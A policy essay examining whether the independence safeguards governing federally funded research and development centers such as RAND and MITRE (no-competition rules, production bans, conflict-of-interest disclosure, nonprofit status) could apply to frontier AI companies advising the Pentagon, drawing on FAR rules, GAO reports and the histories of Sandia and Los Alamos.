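# Whether independence safeguards for nonprofit defense research centers transfer to commercial AI labs

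## Defense research centers and AI labs: the background

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is an organization that does research, engineering or analysis for a United States government agency under a long-term agreement. It gets special access to government information and accepts special restrictions in return. A university, a nonprofit or a company runs each center, so the people who work there are not civil servants. A center's sponsor is the agency that funds it, oversees it and is responsible for its overall use. The best-known operators in defense are the nonprofits RAND, which does policy and strategy analysis, MITRE, which does systems engineering, and the Aerospace Corporation, which works on satellites and launch.

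The Department of Defense turns to these centers when it wants a technical opinion from people with no commercial stake in the answer. Since July 2025 it has also held contracts with four frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department is buying these labs' expertise along with their software, but the labs have a large commercial stake in the answer because they sell to the department, its other suppliers and the public. The question here is whether the safeguards around FFRDCs could work for such companies. A safeguard is any rule or arrangement meant to keep an organization's funder, owners or sales from biasing its judgment.

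### What a center gets and what it gives up

The rules for FFRDCs are in Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing. The long-standing text, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, justifies the centers as a way to meet special long-term needs that neither agency staff nor existing contractors can meet as effectively.

The main argument for using a center instead of civil servants seems to be that agencies have trouble hiring and keeping specialists. The regulation encourages long relationships between agencies and centers because continuity attracts high-quality personnel. A center is also supposed to keep up with its field, know its sponsor's needs and respond quickly.

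An ordinary contractor would have trouble getting the information it needs to evaluate its competitors' work. Suppose the Air Force wants to know whether one company's satellite design will work, and whether a rival's would work better. The evaluator needs both companies' drawings, test results and cost data. Neither company would willingly give those to a third firm that also builds satellites, and the Air Force would have reason to doubt that firm's verdict anyway.

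A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) accepts restrictions in exchange for access. It sees government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, and has more access to government employees, equipment and property than a normal contract allows. It must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency, and stay free of organizational conflicts of interest. An organization has such a conflict when its other business could bias its advice to the government or give it an unfair advantage in a competition. The center is also not supposed to use its privileged access to compete with private firms, and it may work for other agencies only when the private sector does not offer the work.

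A supplier can accept a center reading its files because the center will not later bid against it. The center can forgo bidding because its sponsor undertakes to keep support reasonably steady. If the restrictions were lifted, suppliers would start guarding their data, even if the sponsor told them not to.

### Which text is in force

There are two versions of the FFRDC rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the FAR, and the FAR Council, the interagency body that maintains it, began posting interim replacement text part by part. The Part 35 replacement, posted on the Council's *FAR Overhaul* site in July 2025, moves the FFRDC rules from section 35.017 to a new subpart 35.4. The old section remains in the Code of Federal Regulations.

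The new text governs defense contracts. The Department of Defense, which now issues its memoranda as the Department of War, directed contracting officers in its *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* to use the revised part in place of the codified one from February 1, 2026. The instruction lasts until the department rescinds it or the change is incorporated into the regulations. Most civilian agencies are in the same position, since virtually all federal agencies have adopted the interim texts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

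Most of the redraft is plainer English. The comparison in Schwabe's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting*, by another law firm, counts 828 insertions and deletions across the part, and few of those in the FFRDC rules alter what a center may do. Three are worth knowing about:

- The old text said it was "not the Government's intent" that a center use privileged access to compete with the private sector. The new one says that centers must not.
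- Both texts let the sponsoring agreement limit who else may give the center work. The old list of examples included for-profit organizations and the new one leaves them out, though they are still only examples.
- The old text made the sponsor responsible for checking that work from other agencies fell within the center's purpose. The new text keeps the requirement that all work fit the purpose, but drops the sentence that put the sponsor in charge of it.

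None of this is final. The FAR Council published a formal proposal covering Part 35 on September 18, 2026, with comments due on October 19, and Wiley notes that the Council has given no date for final rules. The main Part 35 changes listed in ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026) concern grants, solicitations and proposal evaluation, not FFRDCs. Still, Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) warns that this second phase has gone further than the interim texts, so the details could change.

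A separate proposal may matter more in the long run. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* explains that a new section 1.109 would make every FAR section not required by statute expire after four years unless the Council renews it. An expired section would remain in the FAR until a further rulemaking removed it. The FFRDC rule restricting new defense centers would be exempt because it comes from a statute, 10 U.S.C. 4126, which the Department of Energy (2025) lists among the requirements that the new Part 35 retains. But subpart 35.4 cites no statute for the bans on production and on competing with private firms. Unless another statute requires these bans, the Council would have to renew them every four years to keep them.

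### The agreement, the centers and the safeguards

Each center's specific terms go into its sponsoring agreement, the written document that sets its mission and limits. Under the new text, the agreement lasts at most five years, and the sponsor may renew it for up to five more after a review. It must state the center's purpose and specify whether the center may take outside work, from whom, and by what procedure. It must forbid the center to compete with other firms for federal contracts, except contracts to operate an FFRDC. It must also set out how the relationship would end, including who owns the capital assets, and how the center will identify and use any retained earnings.

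Setting up a new center is deliberately hard. The sponsor has to verify that no existing source can do the job, publish a notice at least 90 days ahead, inform the White House science office, and get the agency head's approval. It also has to make sure the government has enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work. For a defense center that did not exist before June 2, 1986, the agency must also report to Congress and wait 60 days before spending defense appropriations on it.

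At renewal, the sponsor reviews whether it still needs the work, whether someone else could now do it, and whether the center has kept its objectivity and independence. If the head of the agency then decides against renewal, another agency may take over the sponsorship. If none does, the government phases the center out.

The National Science Foundation keeps the master list of FFRDCs, and sponsors must give it each center's agreement, mission statement and funding data on request. The defense FFRDCs include the centers that RAND, MITRE and Aerospace run, as well as three that the Department of War treats as research laboratories: Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. These three may respond to solicitations for programs that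 promote research, development, demonstration or transfer of technology, so the ban on competing is looser for them than for the centers that mainly give advice.

The table lists the safeguards. Most of the rules come from FAR subpart 35.4, but the rule on board members comes from defense appropriations acts and the nondistribution constraint comes from nonprofit law. Sponsor diversification is a practice that the FAR does not require.

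| Safeguard | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nondistribution constraint | A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to owners or managers | Removes the personal reward for selling more |
| Sponsor diversification | The organization spreads its income over several funders | Lets it survive the loss of any one of them |
| Production ban | No manufacturing in quantity unless legislation authorizes it | Keeps the center from recommending its own products |
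| No-competition rule | No bidding against other firms for federal contracts, except to operate an FFRDC | Makes it safe for suppliers to share data |
| Conflict-of-interest rule | The center must be free of organizational conflicts of interest | Keeps other business from biasing its advice |
| Structural separation | The center is autonomous or an identifiably separate unit of its parent | Keeps the parent's sales away from the advice |
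| Board rule | No defense funds if a board member also sits on the board of a for-profit defense contractor, unless the center has an approved conflict policy | Keeps suppliers' interests out of the boardroom |
| Disclosure | The center opens its affairs to its sponsor | Lets the sponsor spot a breach |
| Periodic review | The sponsor reviews need, alternatives and independence before each renewal | Gives the sponsor a regular chance to correct or leave |

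### What AI labs do for defense customers

On July 14, 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for a possible total of $800 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning chains of tasks that an AI system carries out with some autonomy, for warfighting, intelligence, business and enterprise information systems (CDAO, 2025). CDAO (2025) also describes the awards as a way to bring in the labs' talent to help apply AI to the department's problems and to improve the labs' understanding of national security needs, which makes the arrangement closer to a working relationship than to a software license.

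According to the same announcement, military users were also getting access to the models by other routes. Combatant commands and the Joint Staff had general-purpose access through an Army workspace, and models were embedded in existing platforms such as Advana, which handles the department's data analytics, and the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies. The office called this approach "commercial-first". It made the awards under its own acquisition authority and presented their speed as an achievement, whereas a new FFRDC is created only after notices and waiting periods.

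In 2026 the department signed agreements with more companies and extended the work to classified networks. TechSpot lists eight companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX (the parent of xAI) and Reflection AI. The work covers analysis, logistics and large-scale data processing. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply both models and the cloud computing on which models run. Nvidia's agreement centers on its Nemotron models, which the department can inspect and modify because they are open. Reflection AI had not yet released a model when it signed.

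Anthropic is missing from that list, although its Claude models had been among the few available in classified settings, largely through Maven. After a dispute over contract terms, the department designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. Anthropic is contesting the designation in court. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports an estimate from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that by September 2026 about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other vendors, with the rest due to follow by the end of that month. Maven users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

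It is harder to judge how much the department uses the technology. Both models are also available on GenAI.mil, its new platform for unclassified work, but one official told Vincent that the platform offers no programming access and no way to build agents, and that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is only one anonymous user's account, but it suggests that everyday use lags some way behind the contracts.

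### Where the labs differ from the centers

The labs differ from the defense centers in four ways that are relevant to the safeguards: they work for profit, have many customers, compete for contracts, and control capabilities that the government wants.

Profit is the obvious difference between FFRDCs and AI labs, but Part 35 does allow an industrial firm to run an FFRDC, provided that the center is autonomous or an identifiably separate unit of the firm. The sponsor decides whether a fee is appropriate, and the agreement has to provide for retained earnings. No sponsor has that kind of control over the earnings of an AI lab, whose investors expect a return on the whole company.

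An FFRDC can take outside customers only to the extent that its sponsoring agreement allows. A commercial AI lab sells broadly the same models to anyone who will pay. The Pentagon is one of its very many customers, and the others include contractors whose products the Pentagon might want the lab to assess.

The labs also compete constantly. The July 2025 awards put four direct rivals on the same terms, and the department intends to keep them competing. Michael called its earlier reliance on a single model a mistake because the lead changes every month or even every week. He also compared the rivals publicly, telling reporters that Maven users preferred ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than both. An FFRDC doesn't face such comparisons with private firms because its agreement bars it from competing with them.

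Of the differences between centers and labs, control of the capability comes closest to a reversal. A center closes if its sponsor leaves and no other agency steps in. A lab that loses the Pentagon as a customer keeps its models, staff and other customers, while the Pentagon has to find another supplier and rebuild its systems around the new models. In September 2026, months after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a risk, roughly a tenth of the classified work had still not moved.

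## What independence means, and the argument for transfer

A lab that can lose the Pentagon's business and carry on is more independent than RAND or MITRE in one way. It is less independent in another, because it sells the product that the Pentagon wants advice about. People use the word "independence" for at least four different things:

- Independence of judgment: the organization can tell its funder things that the funder does not want to hear.
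- Financial independence: it can survive if the funder leaves.
- Independence of conduct: it can refuse work, or refuse to let others use its work in certain ways.
- Independence from owners and sales: its owners' returns and its other business do not influence its advice.

An arrangement can strengthen one kind of independence and weaken another. In 1986 the Department of Defense wanted a new center to give technical advice to the Strategic Defense Initiative, its missile defense program. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 11 outside consultants about the plan. According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), one of them liked the idea because the center would have "only one master" and so be free of other organizations' biases. Two others worried that a center created for one program office would be too close to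 that office to look independent. All three could have been right, because the first was considering independence from outside interests and the other two were considering independence from the funder.

### What the rules for centers protect

The rules for defense centers mostly protect a center's judgment and keep it separate from sales. The Federal Acquisition Regulation lists objectivity, independence and freedom from organizational conflicts of interest in one sentence, and the Pentagon has tended to treat them as a single quality. Its description of its special relationship with the centers, as given in GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996), includes independence from "commercial, shareholder, political, and other associations". The Pentagon also explained the production ban as a way to stop prospective profits from swaying a center's judgment.

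The idea seems to be that an adviser with nothing to sell will be candid. That is plausible when the question is about a supplier, but less obvious when it is about the sponsor's own plans, because the sponsor funds the center.

The same rules make a center less financially independent. The Pentagon's instruction *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018) bars its centers from commercial work and requires the primary sponsor's approval before they take work from outside the department. Congress also limits the staff years of work the department can buy from the centers each year.

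The rules also do not protect a center's freedom to refuse work. The instruction requires the primary sponsor to approve every task before it goes on contract, and it limits the center to "core work" that fits its mission. The provisions on oversight, sponsoring agreements and work requests let the sponsor turn down a task on several grounds, but they give the center no right to refuse one because it objects to the purpose.

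In practice the centers have some say in what they study. The heads of nine defense centers all told GAO in 1986 that a center and its sponsor have to develop work plans together, and five of the centers negotiated their work. All nine also had provisions for research they initiated themselves, partly so they could examine questions that sponsors "do not think or want to ask". These provisions let a center add questions of its own but not drop any of the sponsor's.

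Most of the freedom concerns how a center does its work. A Pentagon agreement quoted in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's sponsors' guide promises both the laboratory and its project sponsors "maximum technical freedom" in formulating and executing projects. At Project AIR FORCE, RAND's center for the Air Force, a steering group under the Vice Chief of Staff approves the annual research. Each project also needs a general or a civilian of equivalent rank as its sponsor, according to a U.S. Air Force budget document. An organization that objected to its sponsor's mission would have little reason to accept these terms.

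A center can exercise independent judgment while staying close to its sponsor. It owes the sponsor full disclosure, and its agreement must describe how work is reviewed before publication. The rules therefore protect candor toward the sponsor, much of it in private, and the public may not hear about a center's unwelcome conclusions.

It is hard to say when close supervision becomes control of a center's findings. Under the original plan for the missile defense center, the program's director could have vetoed its choice of president and senior technical staff. Six of the 11 consultants thought a veto over staff would, or probably would, compromise the center's independence, and five thought it probably would not. All nine heads of existing centers thought it would, although two could accept a veto over only the choice of a center's head. GAO found the government's guidelines too broad to provide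 specific criteria.

### Three requests

Suppose the Air Force asks its center whether a new aircraft works. The center builds no aircraft and may not bid against the firm that does, so neither answer can win it a sale. But a negative answer would disappoint the Air Force, which wants the aircraft and helps decide whether to renew the center's agreement. The safeguards protect the center much better from the manufacturer than from the Air Force. According to the watchdog group POGO, senators had similar doubts about a report by the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose analysts had consulted Air Force and Pentagon officials. A right to refuse the job would not help here, because the Air Force would only lose a well-informed adviser.

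Suppose the Pentagon asks an AI lab whether the lab's own model is ready to support targeting, for instance by identifying military vehicles in images. The lab earns money if the answer is yes. The officials asking may also want a yes, in which case both commercial pressure and pressure to please the customer favor that answer. A lab with many other customers could afford to say no, but it would still earn more by saying yes.

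A lab's right to refuse work could make its assessment of its own model harder to interpret. If a lab that dislikes targeting work reports that its model is not ready, the Pentagon cannot easily tell whether that is a technical finding or a policy position. The Pentagon still has to ask the lab, which probably knows more about the model than anyone else.

Finally, suppose the Pentagon asks the lab to drop a contract term that forbids some use of the model. The two sides may agree completely about what the model can do, and the lab may still not want it done. The issue is whether the lab can refuse and whether it can afford to. FFRDC safeguards would be no help, and some would make refusal harder. A lab that had one sponsor and needed permission for outside work would have fewer ways to survive the sponsor's departure. (Whether a vendor should be able to refuse a lawful use at all is a question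 about the government's power over its suppliers.)

A lab's firmness about restrictions is not evidence that its technical advice is impartial. A lab could resist the Pentagon over a restriction and still oversell its model's accuracy, or it could accept every lawful use and report its error rates honestly.

### The argument for transfer

The argument for applying FFRDC safeguards to AI labs has four premises:

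1. The safeguards protect independence at FFRDCs.
2. They do so by identifiable mechanisms.
3. AI labs face the same threats to their independence.
4. The mechanisms would work under a lab's conditions.

If all four premises are true, the safeguards should protect independence at the labs too. But "independence" has to mean the same thing throughout the argument, and the rules for the centers limit that meaning to independent judgment and separation from owners and sales. The FFRDCs' record cannot support a lab's right to refuse, because the centers don't have that right.

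#### Do the safeguards work at the centers?

There is less evidence for this than one might expect after decades of FFRDCs, and some of it is expert opinion. In 1986, GAO's consultants compared eight ways of getting technical advice for the missile defense program and ranked a new FFRDC and a new division of an existing one tied for first. They generally preferred FFRDCs for their records of attracting good people, giving objective help and safeguarding proprietary data. For-profit firms came fifth and scored very low on avoiding conflicts of interest. But the panel had only 11 members, and about half of them also thought FFRDCs and national laboratories tended to perpetuate themselves by pursuing their own agendas.

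Some of the evidence comes from the centers themselves. RAND's history of Project AIR FORCE, which is not a neutral source, describes findings that challenged prevailing thinking and at times strained the partnership with the Air Force. RAND also writes that the partnership survived because the Air Force had learned the value of unexpected advice, which suggests that a patient sponsor may matter as much as any safeguard.

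The Pentagon's own reviews do not fill the gap, because they do not rate objectivity. GAO's *Federal Research* (2019) examined the five defense centers that specialize in studies and analysis. Their sponsors rate them on technical quality, responsiveness, value and timeliness, mostly through questionnaires to the officials who commissioned the work. Two of the reviews reported "overwhelmingly positive" results, but officials would presumably also be pleased with a center that always gave them the answers they wanted.

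The reviews also give examples of useful research, but these are not a random sample. The 2015 review of Project AIR FORCE highlighted 28 of 207 projects, and an Air Force official told GAO that RAND had collected the examples. Neither the department nor the primary sponsors tracked whether anyone had implemented the centers' recommendations. None of these measures shows how often a center gave unwelcome advice that turned out to be right, which would be even more useful to know.

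A skeptic could argue that any candor at the centers comes from good staff, and that ordinary firms could match it without the special restrictions. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for such firms, argued in the 1990s that contract language had mitigated conflicts of interest in industry. In 2022 GAO still reported industry complaints that others could provide similar support if the Pentagon opened FFRDC contracts to competition. These firms want the centers' work, which is a reason to discount their view somewhat. But the Pentagon's position, as GAO recorded it in 1996, mostly restates the premise the skeptic questions, since it held that the restrictions were sufficient and the risk of abuse was low.

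The premise is strongest when applied to conflicts of interest over sales, because a center that builds no satellites cannot profit from recommending its own. That point doesn't depend on survey evidence, but the claim that the safeguards lead centers to tell their sponsors unwelcome truths rests mainly on opinion and self-report.

#### Can anyone tell which mechanisms do the work?

Each safeguard has a sensible purpose, but defense centers get these rules as a package, so their record says little about which ones matter.

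GAO's consultants also disagreed about whether choosing a contractor by competition compromised independence more than choosing one without it. Three thought it did, four thought it compromised independence less, and three thought it made no difference.

Safeguards varied somewhat between centers, which might have helped show whether stricter ones lead to more objective advice. In the 1990s the CNA Corporation, which runs the Center for Naval Analyses, required an annual conflict-of-interest statement from every employee, while MITRE's sponsoring agreement contained only a general promise to avoid conflicts. GAO described the difference in 1996 but did not show that the Navy got more objective advice as a result.

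The safeguards may also depend on one another. GAO warned in 1988 that exposing the centers to market competition would fundamentally change their relationship with their sponsors. If so, a lab that adopted the conflict-of-interest rules but kept competing might benefit much less from them than a center does.

#### Are the threats the same?

The production ban addresses the risk that an adviser will recommend its own product, and labs clearly face that risk. They are less exposed to pressure from a single sponsor that controls their whole income, but they have investors to satisfy. A lab could also lose sales elsewhere if other buyers learned of a negative report on one of its models.

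The main difference between the study centers and the AI labs is the size of their conflicts of interest. The conflicts the centers described to GAO in 2019 were small and fixable. A RAND employee inherited stock in the middle of a project and sold it. CNA had an employee whose spouse worked for the Navy, and it moved the employee to a different project. The Institute for Defense Analyses can waive a holding of less than $15,000 in a single company.

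A lab cannot deal with its main conflict this way. Its employees could sell any company shares, but they would still work for the company whose model they were assessing. Reassigning them would not help, since their replacements would have the same employer. The FFRDC procedures are meant to catch individual conflicts in an organization that is mostly free of them, but a lab that assesses its own model has a conflict from the start.

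#### Would the mechanisms survive the move?

The 1986 consultants anticipated the main problem with a for-profit adviser. They thought that a company would be reluctant to exclude itself from the missile defense program's hardware contracts, and that it would have a conflict of interest if it did not. The advisory center was to receive less than one percent of the program's budget, so a company would have had to give up its chance at most of the rest to compete for the advisory work. One consultant added that other firms would hesitate to share proprietary data with such an adviser.

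An AI lab would probably find such a trade even less attractive, because it would have to stop selling the product that already provides its income. In return, a center usually gets long-term support from its sponsor, which a lab with many customers needs less.

Still, two of the 11 consultants ranked for-profit firms first. One thought a private company would be best at systems integration and program management, and the other cited competitive pressure and the ease of hiring and firing. The government might reasonably accept some conflict of interest in exchange for better expertise. Some safeguards would also cost a lab far less than a ban on selling its models, so the premise could hold for only some safeguards.

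### When a safeguard binds a company

A safeguard binds a company if someone can impose it, the company would accept it rather than leave, and a breach would be seen and punished. The second condition is much easier to meet at an FFRDC, which exists to serve its sponsor, than at a commercial lab, which can decline the contract.

A simple disclosure rule would require every member of a lab's board, and every employee who advises the Pentagon on the lab's behalf, to report outside jobs and financial interests to the Pentagon.

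Congress could attach a disclosure requirement for AI labs to appropriations, or the Pentagon could write one into its contracts. Congress has attached a similar condition to defense money since fiscal year 1992, in its rule on center board members who also serve on contractors' boards. The Pentagon's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (DFARS) includes that condition under *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*.

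A lab would probably accept the rule too, since it wouldn't have to give up any products or customers. RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses have automated their conflict screening, so the paperwork seems manageable. A few directors with large investments might object, but that seems a weak reason for a lab to give up defense work.

The rule could fail if violations go undetected. GAO's 1996 report recounted that the 141 people who served as FFRDC trustees in fiscal year 1993 had affiliations with 447 private firms. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 1994 that every organization running a defense center had an approved conflict policy and that all the board members had disclosed their affiliations, but the contracting officers for nine of the ten centers were personally unaware of those affiliations. The trustees had followed the rule, but those officers would have been unlikely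 to notice if a trustee had left something out.

A disclosure rule can also cover too few people. In a review of centers at four departments, GAO recommended that Homeland Security and Health and Human Services revise their conflict-of-interest policies to cover center employees who could influence research findings. A lab's rule would have to cover the engineers who run the evaluations as well as the executives who present the results.

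Representatives of CNA told GAO in 2019 that employees who skip required ethics training lose access to the timecard system and get no pay until they finish. A contract with a lab could include a similar penalty. A named official would read the disclosures before each payment, check a sample against other records, and withhold the money if anything was missing.

With those additions, the disclosure rule would probably be binding, but it would reveal conflicts of interest without removing them. The Pentagon would know that the engineer vouching for a model owned shares in the company selling it, but would still have to decide how far to trust the engineer's advice.

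## Nonprofit status and limits on profit

RAND has no shares, so its employees can't own any. Like any nonprofit, it may pay reasonable salaries and save its surplus or spend it on its mission, but it can't pay the surplus out to owners or managers, a rule known as the nondistribution constraint.

### Why a buyer might prefer a nonprofit

*The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, gives the standard explanation of why nonprofit status matters. Some buyers cannot tell whether they got what they paid for. Someone who gives money to feed people overseas, for example, never sees the food arrive. A for-profit supplier could deliver less than it promised and keep the difference. A nonprofit's managers could also deliver less, but they have less reason to do so because they could not keep the savings. Hansmann called the underlying problem "contract failure",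 because an ordinary contract gives little protection to a buyer who cannot check performance.

Technical advice fits this description fairly well. If a center advises the Air Force to buy one satellite design over another, the Air Force may wait ten years to learn how well the satellite works, and it will never learn how the rejected design would have done. If the satellite performs poorly, it can be hard to tell whether the cause was bad advice or bad luck.

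The Pentagon is otherwise not much like the donor, because it buys from the same centers year after year and is supposed to have enough expertise of its own to judge their work. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, a reply to Hansmann, argues that contract failure helps explain nonprofits that serve donors but only confuses the analysis of those that serve customers. On that view, the Pentagon would need some other reason to prefer a nonprofit, since it receives the reports it pays for. This seems too quick for strategic advice, because an official can receive a report without being able to tell whether it is right.

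A more basic objection is that nonprofits may not be more honest than for-profits. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) finds that they are not generally more trustworthy, and that it is a mistake to compare what nonprofit and for-profit managers gain from cheating. The comparison could mislead partly because managers also have something to lose. A nonprofit manager who gains little by cheating may also risk little if no investor is watching the organization's reputation. Hwang and Lund (2025), who treat the spread of nonprofit enterprise as a puzzle, also see limits to Hansmann's theory.

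Even if Hansmann is right, the constraint deals with only one source of bias, which is pressure from owners. A nonprofit center has no owners, and its managers cannot take a dividend, but they may still want a larger staff, better salaries and a renewed agreement, all of which depend on the sponsor that funds the center.

Investors and many employees of a frontier AI lab own shares that gain value when the Pentagon buys the lab's models. Barring the lab from distributing profits would remove this incentive, but the lab needs investors to pay for training, and Hansmann counted poor access to capital among the drawbacks of the nonprofit form. A lab probably could not adopt a full ban and stay at the frontier, so the realistic options are partial, such as limiting profit only on defense work.

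### How the Pentagon controls a center's surplus

The government usually reimburses a center's costs, but some ordinary business expenses do not qualify, and a center that can take little other work has few ways to pay them. The National Science Foundation's inspector general's office explains the management fee as a way to cover these expenses (NSF OIG, 2024).

The defense rules follow the same idea. Under DFARS's *Fee requirements for FFRDCs*, the contracting officer should first consider whether a nonprofit center needs any fee at all. The officer looks at the center's retained earnings from defense work, its plans for buildings and equipment, the cash it needs to operate, and the necessary costs that nobody reimburses. The officer may not use the "weighted guidelines", the Pentagon's usual formula for setting a contractor's profit. The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulations System (1998)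 exempted the centers from that formula on the grounds that their fees should be based on need, rather than rewarding risk as an ordinary contractor's profit does.

The Department of Defense instruction on FFRDCs adds controls after the money is paid. The center must justify each element of its fee. The contracting officer reviews every year whether those justifications proved valid, and the department decides which uses of the center's reserves are appropriate. A company that accepted these terms would have little control over its earnings from the work.

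The fees paid to nonprofit defense research centers have caused arguments for decades. GAO questioned the purpose, amount and use of these fees in 1969, when sponsored nonprofits received about $9 million a year in fees. According to GAO's 1982 report, opponents considered these organizations quasi-governmental and saw no reason to pay them a fee. Supporters wanted fees for reserves, facilities and independent research, and as insurance against losing a contract. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1995) examined how MITRE had used its fees and recommended that the Secretary of Defense issue guidance. The nondistribution constraint prevents an organization from paying its surplus to shareholders, but someone still has to check how the organization spends it.

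A center with smaller reserves has more to fear from displeasing its sponsor, so tight control of its surplus may protect taxpayers but make the center less candid. In fiscal year 1994, the Institute for Defense Analyses put 41 percent of its fee toward contingencies. Contracting officers were then supposed to consider contingency funding when deciding on a fee, but the current list of considerations in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) omits it.

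The size of the fee is weak evidence of how strongly profit motivates an operator. The table gives some fiscal year 1994 figures from a GAO fact sheet and percentages calculated from them.

| Operator | Type | Centers | Costs ($ million) | Fee ($ million) | Fee as share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Nonprofit | Its three defense centers | 65.4 | 3.9 | 6.0% |
| MITRE | Nonprofit | Its defense center | 379.9 | 17.9 | 4.7% |
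| Aerospace Corporation | Nonprofit | Its defense center | 370.2 | 15.5 | 4.2% |
| MIT | University | Lincoln Laboratory | 273.1 | 0 | 0% |
| Martin Marietta | Company | Sandia | 1,376.4 | 10.6 | 0.8% |
| University of California | University | Los Alamos, Livermore and Berkeley | 2,278.9 | 14.0 | 0.6% |

Martin Marietta, the company in the table, earned a much lower fee rate than RAND, MITRE or Aerospace. GAO cautioned against simple comparisons because the agencies used different rules and the centers did different work. The Department of Energy's laboratories also generally used government facilities, while the defense centers used their own and paid for some of them from their fees. Aerospace spent 57 percent of its fee on its own research program and 36 percent on capital. Martin Marietta could distribute its fee to shareholders, but Aerospace, as a nonprofit, could not.

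### Companies already run some centers

The best-known defense centers are nonprofits, but the Federal Acquisition Regulation also lets companies operate FFRDCs, and companies have long done so. In 1995, GAO found that nonprofits and universities ran all the defense centers, while companies ran four of the Department of Energy's 18 centers.

An AI lab would still have trouble qualifying under current defense policy. The Department of Defense instruction restricts the center's parent organization as well as the center. The parent may work for public bodies and nonprofits, but the sponsor will not normally authorize it to work for for-profit companies, with an exception for universities. Commercial labs earn much of their revenue from such companies, so the policy would rule out most of a lab's work even if the lab put its defense advisers in a separate unit. The Pentagon wrote this policy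 and could change it.

The Energy laboratories are therefore the best place to look for evidence on whether a profit-making operator damages objectivity.

#### Sandia

Sandia, in New Mexico, began as the branch of Los Alamos that designed and assembled the non-nuclear parts of bombs. The University of California managed it at first but wanted to give it up because its regents thought a university should not do ordnance work in peacetime. In May 1949 President Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to take over.

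AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, insisted that the company earn no profit or fee for running Sandia. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman 1988), a history written for the laboratory, traces this to the "Merchants of Death" stigma, the public hostility DuPont had faced for profiting from munitions. Wilson was protecting AT&T's reputation, and Furman does not suggest that he was thinking about the quality of Sandia's advice.

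Wilson also worried about a lawsuit the Justice Department had filed in January 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. Sandia Lab News (2019) lists the lawsuit and the fee among the concerns he raised with Atomic Energy Commission officials on May 30. He pointed out that the government was asking for help from the same combination of companies it was trying to break up. According to a memo in Wilson's files, the commission's chairman later hinted that the Justice Department had no plans to press the case. AT&T accepted on July 1, and its subsidiary began managing Sandia on November 1.

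Furman denies that AT&T took the job mainly to help itself in court. The Justice Department did refuse to postpone the case, but the case did not move forward until 1951. A settlement in 1956 imposed strict regulation but let AT&T keep Western Electric, and over the years the Department of Defense became AT&T's ally in its antitrust battles. Furman was writing for a laboratory that AT&T still managed, so her view of its motives calls for some caution. Even by her account, the contract offered AT&T little "except governmental good will", and that good will was very valuable to a company facing a breakup.

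A company can forgo all profit on a contract and still want something from the government. An AI lab that advised the Pentagon at cost might want lighter regulation, export permissions or an advantage over its rivals.

AT&T's arrangement lasted until 1993, when the company operating Sandia National Laboratories became a subsidiary of Martin Marietta. Sandia passed to a subsidiary of Honeywell in 2017. The laboratory otherwise kept doing the same work after the switch from no fee to a fee, so comparing its candor before and after would be a good test of whether profit affects candor. Nobody seems to have measured this.

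#### Los Alamos and Livermore

The University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore from their founding until the government put the contracts up for competition. A consortium of the university, the engineering company Bechtel and other firms took over Los Alamos in June 2006, and a similar group took over Livermore in October 2007. In fiscal year 1994 the university had earned $14 million in fees for running Los Alamos, Livermore and Berkeley together. Twenty years later the consortium could earn about $63 million for Los Alamos alone.

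The government could also withhold that money. In 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository, and the Department of Energy cut the consortium's fee for the year to about $6 million. In 2018 it gave the Los Alamos contract to a group made up entirely of nonprofits: the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle.

Two outside reviews examined the laboratories under company-led management. The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2012) reported a badly broken relationship between the laboratories and the agency that oversees them. It attributed much of the trouble to lost trust and the agency's micromanagement, and put less weight on the change of contractor. A panel appointed by Congress and led by Norman Augustine and Richard Mies was more critical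 of the contractors' fees. Its 2014 report recommended replacing performance-based fees with fixed ones because the contest over fees was drawing attention away from the mission.

Performance fees are a problem partly because officials have to tie them to things they can measure. In an early example from GAO's 1995 fact sheet, the Department of Energy had just rewritten its contract for Argonne National Laboratory to include objective measures, one of which was paying 95 percent of vendors' invoices on time. It is hard to imagine a similar target for telling the sponsor something unwelcome. If the sponsor graded the laboratory's candor, the laboratory would have a reason to be candid only about things the sponsor was willing to hear.

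#### What follows for profit and objectivity

These cases show that a company can run a sensitive national laboratory for decades without an obvious collapse in the quality of its work. They don't support the stronger claim that profit is harmless, because the reviews mostly studied management and scientific quality, and a laboratory can do excellent science while softening its conclusions for a sponsor.

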